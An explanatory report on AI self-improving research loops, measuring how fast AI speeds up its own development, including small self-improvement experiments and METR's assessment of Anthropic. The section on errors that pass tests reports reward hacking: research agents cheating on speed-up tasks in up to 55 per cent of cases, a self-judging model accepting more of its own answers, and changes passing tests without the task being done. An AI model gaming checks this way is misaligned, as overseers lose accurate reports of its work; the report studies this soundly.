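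| Open and closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

The lag between open and closed models varies by skill and by test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of about 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may be tuning them more heavily to public tests. Epoch's figures may also understate the lag because closed companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

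The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, but the comparison is weak because one figure is an average over five months and the other over almost three years. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months to between 4 and 7. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, and that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate and the benchmark results could both be accurate, since the benchmarks may not test those skills.

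A steady lag in months gives no information about p, because developers on the same curve keep a constant lag whatever its shape. Epoch also measures the gap in capability, which is more useful for estimating p. That gap averaged 8 index points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag stayed at four months while the gap kept widening, the leaders would be accelerating on this scale.

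The lag provides evidence about spillovers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If every company's computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total has, a company with a tenth as much is almost two years behind, which is far longer than the lag of four to seven months. The comparison is rough, because the highest-scoring open models may come from better-funded companies, but it suggests that followers make up much of the difference by other means.

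Epoch considers three ways that companies with little computing power might keep up with the leaders. It doubts that they invent better methods faster, because the leaders run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but the leaders copy too. The most effective way is to train on the outputs of a leading model, often called distillation. Epoch loosely estimates that this makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, though probably not a tenfold one. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to pass on many of the abilities of DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Claude.

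SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* argues that the gap between the leading company and the others widens and narrows in cycles instead of following one trend. The leader jumps ahead when it finds something new, such as reasoning models, and the others close the gap once they work out what it did. On this account, the average lag depends on how often the jumps come. If AI research made the next jump arrive before the others had caught up, the gap would no longer close between jumps.

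Self-improvement could also make it harder for followers to catch up. Leading companies can run more copies of the best AI on their own research, and Epoch expects this could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. They can withhold their strongest models from customers, so that followers cannot distill them. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. At the recent pace, that delay would put it three months of progress behind. If the leader's research became eight times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for full automation, the same delay would put it behind by two years of progress at the old pace.

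## What small self-improving systems have shown

How far a leader could pull ahead depends on how much each improvement in its AI helps to produce the next. This is hard to measure inside a company, where staff, chips and models all change at once, but small experiments are easier to interpret. In a typical experiment, an AI system rewrites some code, an automatic test scores the new version, and the system keeps the change if the score rises.

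Such a loop can produce a better product, such as faster training code, without making the system better at finding the next improvement. The better product can still help research by saving computing power. But unless the system also becomes more skilful, it has to find harder and harder improvements with the skill it started with.

### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and builds on the versions that score best. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's own training code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini therefore helped speed up its own training, but the feedback was very weak. The two figures imply that this part took up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

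In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent experiment for two days with the code that trains a small language model, a set-up he called autoresearch. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, the changes also made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. *Auto-research*, by the newsletter writer adlrocha, gives the times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 hours after, an average saving of about 0.6 per cent per change on code that was already heavily optimised. Some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and Karpathy warned that "these things are fragile". The agent never changed itself, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can make itself better at finding improvements.

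Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger speed-ups on a similar task. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

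If the original code took 52 minutes, Opus 4 would cut that to about 17 minutes, the human to 13 and Mythos Preview to one. Anthropic warns that the speed-up multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent a real-world training speed-up. This probably explains much of the difference from Karpathy's 11 per cent. The test is good evidence that newer models are far better at optimising code for a fixed goal. It does not show that the older models' work made the newer ones better, since people and more computing power also contributed.

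Anthropic also had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

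### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with tests.

One self-improving system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading and editing files. In each round, an agent analyzes its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, while the language model stays the same. The new version is then tested on programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive, from which any agent may be chosen to produce the next version.

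After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it tried on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full test. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

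| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, the starting agent produced 19 of the 30 points of improvement without getting better at making improvements. Its gains came early and then tapered off, while the full system continued to improve. The full system's advantage looks real, because its Polyglot score varied by only about 2 points between repeated runs. It is unclear whether longer runs would have kept raising the score.

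The improvements did not always carry over to other language models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 per cent on that benchmark, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

The company Weco AI applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites a research agent and grades it on tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher grade means better use of that budget. The agent never sees the data used for its grade.

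Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. AIDE² accepted rewrites 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements did not come faster as the run went on.

The final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside tests, including weather forecasting, which none of the grading tasks resembled. The version from the 47th rewrite did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not improve results on every test.

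Systems can also change their models. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent first rewrote its surrounding code, which raised its score on a test of factual knowledge from 82 to 85 per cent. The rewritten agent then made 48 training examples and trained its model on them, reaching 88 per cent. Two gains of three points each are too few to show whether progress was speeding up or levelling off.

### Tests for a better improver

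A rising score does not by itself show that the improver has become better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although they are equally skilful. An improver that is getting better can also look as if it is getting worse, because gains shrink near a perfect score.

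A swap test solves this problem by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then comparing what they produce. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the later improver's advantage must come from what it has learned, not from extra trials, computing power or human help.

Researchers seldom test whether a self-improving system has become better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, including 90 that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Only 22 per cent of the 90 checked the results of two or more complete runs.

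By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine provides only indirect evidence. The full system did better than a version whose improver never changed, which shows that letting the improver change was useful, but the two runs soon worked on different agents. The improver's skill was also narrow. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took agents from runs on two other tasks and had them build a grader for answers to mathematics olympiad problems. They made almost no progress, even though people had adapted the system to the earlier tasks.

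*Hyperagents* also tests a version that, unlike the original system, can edit its own procedure for making improvements. Over 100 rounds, its median score for predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71. Its score for designing the rewards that train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When this procedure was fixed, the final scores were 0 and 0.21.

Zhang and colleagues then moved these improvers to the mathematics task and kept each one fixed for 50 rounds. The original improver's median gain was zero, whereas the evolved ones produced large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the program that makes improvements, which had acquired features such as a memory and performance tracking.

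This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a loop can produce a better improver. But the starting grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An improver that had learned to correct such errors would have had a large advantage even if it was little better at anything else. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Showing that would require each new improver to beat the last by a growing margin.

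In AIDE²'s main run, the agent built by Weco's engineers made all the changes, so the run could not show whether the evolved agent was better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues then tested this directly by putting the agent from the 47th rewrite in charge and comparing it with the engineers' agent. Each agent made three runs of 50 rounds from the same starting point.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent reached its final range in about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. So although the evolved agent was better at the research tasks, it was not clearly better at improving research agents.

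### Errors that pass the test

A loop can appear to make progress when its changes do nothing, because some useless changes will score well by luck on a noisy test. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop would accept an average of 4.2 out of 99 useless proposals if the errors in their scores are independent. AIDE² accepted seven proposals in its main run, and two and four in two repeat runs. These counts are weak evidence of progress, so its results on outside tests matter much more.

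A harmful change that passes the test is worse, because later rounds build on it. Suppose each round raises a system's capability by 5 per cent but also introduces faults that reduce it by 6 per cent, and the test detects only the improvement. Real capability is then multiplied by 0.987 (1.05 × 0.94) each round. After 50 rounds, measured capability has grown 11.5-fold while real capability has fallen by almost half.

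| Share of the faults that testing removes | Change in real capability each round | Real capability after 50 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.3% | 0.52 |
| One third | +0.8% | 1.49 |
| Two thirds | +2.9% | 4.2 |
| All | +5% | 11.5 |

When testing removes just over a fifth of the faults, the system neither improves nor decays. Near that point, a small change in the quality of testing determines whether it improves or decays. In Burtsev's reproduction number, work that fails its tests weakens the feedback, but faults that pass the tests can turn a gain into a loss.

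The calculation assumes that nobody finds the faults later. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive offers some protection, because the system can return to an older agent when a change turns out badly. Without the archive, the SWE-bench score rose by only 3 points. AIDE² always edits the agent with the best grade so far, so it has no such protection from a lucky score. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one wrongly accepted rewrite could derail the rest of a run.

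Faults are especially likely to go unnoticed when an AI raises its score without doing the work the score should measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it by asking their agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then using the programs in real training runs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The starting agent cheated in 55 per cent of cases, the agent from the 47th rewrite in 39 per cent and the final agent in 32 per cent.

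Self-improvement does not always make reward hacking worse, even when nobody selects the agents for honesty. AIDE² repaired a faulty scoring program that it could have exploited. Hiding the grading data may have helped, because a trick that raised only the visible score would not have earned a better grade. However, the experiment did not identify the cause.

Chen and colleagues cite less encouraging cases. In one study, a language model that judged its own answers accepted more and more of them, while the proportion that were correct stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the same mistakes, so a second AI is not necessarily an independent check. In a robotics study, changes repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the intended task.

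If the loop also changes its judge, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and a rising curve may only show that the judge has become more lenient. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each new judge with a fixed outside standard. Abilities the loop does not score can also drift. *RSI-Env* found that gains on the chosen test sometimes came with losses elsewhere. Anthropic raises the more serious possibility that rare bad behaviour in today's models could become more common as models build their successors.

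### Training on model-made data

Errors can also build up through training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade if each generation trains on data contaminated by the output of earlier ones (recounted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, 2026). In this process, known as model collapse, the data lose variety and each model passes its errors to the next.

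A simple case shows why keeping real data helps. Suppose the first model estimates an average from a sample of real measurements, and each later model estimates it from a new sample that its predecessor generated. Each sample adds a random error of the same typical size. If each model uses only the latest sample, the errors accumulate without limit. If each model averages all the samples so far, including the real one, the nth sample has a weight of 1/n and adds to the expected squared error only in proportion to 1/n², so the total stays bounded.

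| Generation | Squared error using only the latest sample | Squared error using all samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Eventually | No limit | 1.64 |

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that a similar limit applies to linear regression, a basic statistical method. They also found that language models did not collapse when model-generated data accumulated alongside the original data. AI companies can therefore avoid the worst version of the problem by keeping their original data.

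Mixing in real data may not remove all the harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of model-generated data can prevent larger training sets from improving a model. The two findings are compatible, because an error can stop growing from one generation to the next without falling to zero.

An outside check can add new information to model-generated data, as the rules of Go did when AlphaGo Zero trained on games against itself. Training on such data is therefore riskier for self-improvement in fields where nobody can reliably check the answers.

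### The proposed introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection* suggests that AI can sustain its own improvement only above an introspection threshold. To reach it, the AI must have a sufficiently complete description of itself and be able to use that description to simulate and change how it works. Below the threshold, improvement might fade, depend on outside help or turn into decline.

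The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s studied machines that build other machines. He argued that a machine below some critical size can make only machines simpler than itself, while a larger one can make machines at least as complex as itself. A machine that copies itself needs a working part and a stored description of the whole. Jiang Zhang and colleagues combine this with Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from mathematical logic which implies that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, and argue that current language models have this ability only in part.

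The theorem is sound, but it does not show that improvement compounds only above such a threshold. Very short programs can print their own code, so a system can have a complete description of itself and still be unable to improve. The paper itself proves that no general method can determine whether a change would be an improvement, and says that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

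Compounding may not require complete introspection either. People and AI systems already improve language models by trial and error without fully understanding them. Self-knowledge could raise the reproduction number, but so could better tests or faster experiments. Complete introspection is more plausibly necessary for a system working entirely alone, which is the case Zhang and colleagues analyse. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and have no single measure of it, so nobody can yet test whether improvement changes when a system crosses it.

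The limits they cite also have simpler explanations. Language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, but they may only need a reliable test. In a 2024 experiment called STOP, which *Dalek* (2026) summarises, a program repeatedly used a language model to improve itself. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. General programming skill could explain this apparent threshold as well as introspection could.

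### From a small loop to a research organisation

Small systems have shown that AI can improve programs that do AI research, sometimes in ways that work on unfamiliar tasks. They also allow swap tests, which are much harder to run in a company that cannot restart its research from the same point. But their growth curves are a poor guide to the growth of a whole organisation.

In most of these experiments, the language model stayed fixed, so the loop could improve only the code around it and was likely to level off. A company can also change the model, its data and its chips, and its staff can choose a new approach when progress stalls. A plateau in a small loop therefore does not show that research as a whole would level off too.

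Small loops also leave out much of what makes research slow. AIDE² completed a round about every two hours. If each round required three months to train a leading model, 99 rounds in a row would take about 25 years. Companies avoid much of that delay by combining many changes in one model, but this makes it harder to tell which changes helped and which did harm.

People also chose the small systems' goal and score in advance. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research without such a score, and the agents did the engineering well but the research badly. Success at raising a score is therefore better evidence of how well AI can do the checkable part of a company's work than of how well it can choose what to study.

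A whole company could be given a swap test by comparing similar teams that use an older and a newer model, if the newer model came from the company's own AI-assisted research, but the test would cost a lot. Even for AIDE², six runs of 50 rounds were too few to distinguish between two agents, and Srikanth and colleagues considered a decisive test prohibitively expensive.

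## How strong the feedback is inside AI companies

Without a swap test, estimates of the strength of the feedback loop inside a company are indirect. The quantity to estimate is how much a gain in one generation of models adds to the next when the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues express this quantity as a product of three factors:

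loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

The first factor is r, the returns to research. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three exceeds 1, the same threshold as for the reproduction number.

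Existing data give rough values for the first and third factors. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research staff and chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's general capability index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

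They have almost no evidence on the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be for each doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. Each extra index point would need to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency would add 4.5 points and so roughly double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

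Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point, which implies a loop strength of a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

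The conclusion is fragile. Only the first row of the table is theirs. Each of the others changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Rise in research effort per index point | Rise needed for a self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9% | 15% |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% |
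| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |
| Running AI researchers takes 10% of spending and grew a hundredfold in a year | 9% | 20% |

The second row uses an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff become four times as productive but the chips do not, research effort rises by only about 60 per cent. Loop strength is then about 0.2, at the top of Naam's range.

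The third row shows why averaging over a long period can mislead. The early models helped little, so the latest ones may have contributed most of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The fourth row uses a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers improvements at every stage of development. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the index. If the computing power used for training also grows four- or fivefold a year, tenfold gains in efficiency should add about 25 points a year, but the leading score has risen by only about 15 a year. Threefold gains would add about 17.

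The last row is an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would make the return on that effort lower than calculated.

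Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the second factor without asking staff how productive they feel. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that a one-point rise in the index is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the rise in total research effort. To reach the threshold, AI researchers would have to take up about half of research spending at the upper value and all of it at the lower. These studies date from 2023, so the values may be too low for today's agents, but they suggest that the loop could not sustain itself while most research money went on people and experiments.

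### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR's staff on the project were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

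METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The estimate depends on which models and methods are used.

| Estimate | Multiple of Anthropic's earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
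| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because METR included newer, unreleased models, so the rise across the first three rows doesn't necessarily show a steady acceleration over a few weeks. The 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible explanations: the method behind the higher figure may understate Anthropic's earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

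METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. If so, the extra progress must have come from better software, and software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, with training computing power still growing four- or fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about three times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. That is a large change, but well below the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation. The calculation applies industry-wide growth rates to one company, and it counts any tuning of models to the benchmarks as a gain in efficiency.

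METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but calls the figure very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that without AI's help, Anthropic's pace would have risen about 1.2-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

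This is stronger evidence of a real feedback effect than the earlier evidence was. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd doubted that Anthropic's researchers had become productive enough to explain the recent jump. Another possible explanation was that Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger model, perhaps five times the size of its predecessor, which would bring forward gains that Anthropic could not keep repeating. The later models and METR's finding on the computing power used in training make that explanation less likely for the year as a whole.

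People still direct the work. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

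Even if the reports are accurate, the doubling in productivity would exceed the 15 per cent threshold only if the newer model scored less than about five index points above Mythos 5. Chips and experiments also limit research, so the gap would have to be smaller still.

METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments will soon stop the acceleration. But METR changed its assessment several times as it learned more, and has little confidence in it.

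### Missing evidence and the choice of baseline

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can see the conclusions but can't check the reasoning. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) mainly objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it.

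Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the exact causes could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

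The public evidence also has weaknesses. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025, the period it used for comparison, may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace is 25 per cent faster than that, the 1.9-fold acceleration shrinks to about 1.5-fold.

Claude also does best at tasks of this kind. According to Anthropic, it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. Some evidence suggests that its judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing well at one decision point is easier than choosing what to study for months, so the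 result suggests that Claude's disadvantage in choosing goals has shrunk but remains.

### Automation measures and public models

Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction as METR's. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

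Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported in September that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, as rated by its own models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

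The share is a poor measure of how strong the feedback loop is. Even if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did that 26 per cent at human speed and quality, the pace would not change. The index can also miss large gains from AI assistance on work that people lead, where METR found most of the effect.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its claim to have built the intern rests on its own measurements. Like Anthropic's index, the claim describes how much work AI can take on but doesn't establish how much faster the next model arrives.

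The pace looks different in public models. On Epoch's index, the leading score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the trend since 2024 and far from a doubling of the pace. The two findings can both be right because Epoch's frontier uses the best public model from any company, so a company can improve faster than the frontier by catching up with it. METR also included models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise.

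An earlier acceleration shows that AI progress can speed up for many reasons. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures of capability, models trained to reason step by step had improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so progress could have sped up without AI doing AI research.

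A general index can also rise faster because a developer's models improve in a weak area. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have usually scored higher on software engineering, and lower on mathematics, than expected from their general scores. The mathematics gap was smaller for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Closing that gap would raise the general score, but it might not speed up Anthropic's research much, because that research depends more on engineering.

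### Why a doubled pace does not settle the question

A loop well below the self-sustaining threshold can double the pace of progress as long as other inputs keep growing. Suppose that more staff and chips would add 10 index points a year by themselves, and that each point gained eventually leads to another half point through the loop. The extra staff and chips then bring 10 points, the loop adds 5, those 5 lead to 2.5 more, and so on, for a total of 20 points a year. In general,

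long-run pace = pace without feedback / (1 − loop strength)

A loop strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. If staff and chips then stopped growing, the 10 points would disappear and the rest would fade too.

If there was no feedback in the earlier period, METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.47, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to loop strengths of 0.33 to 0.64. If AI is responsible for only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the central value falls to about 0.38. These values are close to the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues, but they do not prove that the loop is below the threshold, because the formula assumes that the pace has settled, and a runaway loop would also reach 1.9 while its pace was still rising.

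In the next table, the pace starts at 1 and the loop takes effect one generation at a time, while staff and chips keep growing as before. Each generation's gain is the original gain plus the loop strength times the previous generation's gain.

| Generations after the loop takes effect | Loop strength 0.5 | Loop strength 1 | Loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
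| 2 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 5 | 7.4 |

All three paces lie within METR's interval after one generation, but they are far apart after four. A single measurement of a doubled pace therefore can't distinguish a loop that is about to level off from one that is about to run away.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but that does not settle whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, which by definition requires no growth in any outside input. Anthropic may also have bought more computing power for running AI agents. The 80 per cent attributed to AI may include both the use of better models for research, which is part of the software loop, and spending on more copies of the same model, which is an investment.

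### Measurements that could settle it

Repeating METR's assessment after each new generation of models would show whether the pace was levelling off. To separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of extra spending, each assessment would need to use the same tasks and methods and record staff, experiments and the computing power used for AI agents.

The time between generations matters as much as their number. At two months each, the four generations in the table take eight months, and at six months each they take two years. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The generation time cannot be calculated from these dates, because a company can train several models in parallel, and a model finished in September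 could not have helped to plan one whose training had already begun. METR would need to know when staff started using each model and when the resulting improvements entered a later one.

Companies could also publish the missing terms in the loop condition. Cunningham and colleagues ask each company to report how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of its technical advances AI produced. They also propose a cheap survey in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

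Productivity surveys are a weaker substitute. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of one in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Counts of code are also ambiguous. METR (2026) explained in July that an eightfold increase in merged code could mean either that AI speeds up coding at least 23-fold but the extra code is not very useful, or that the speed-up is smaller and the extra code is more valuable.

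The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to withhold it from some researchers and compare their progress with that of the others. This has become difficult because people now avoid working without AI. In a study of software developers, METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 per cent had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped less with the remaining tasks, so the study probably underestimated its effect. A company could avoid this problem by assigning projects before deciding at random which teams may use AI.

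Such a trial would measure the total benefit of today's AI, but the loop condition depends on the benefit of a slightly better AI. A swap test between teams using an older and a newer model would measure that, but detecting a small difference would take a very large number of teams. If the output of similar teams typically varies by about half, telling a 15 per cent gain from a 9 per cent gain with 80 per cent reliability would take roughly 1,400 teams on each model.

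If the models were ten index points apart, the same rates would compound to gains of about 4-fold and 2.4-fold, and 14 teams on each model would be enough. The result would be an average over those ten points, so it could miss a feedback loop that had strengthened only recently. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the benefit per point was rising towards the threshold.
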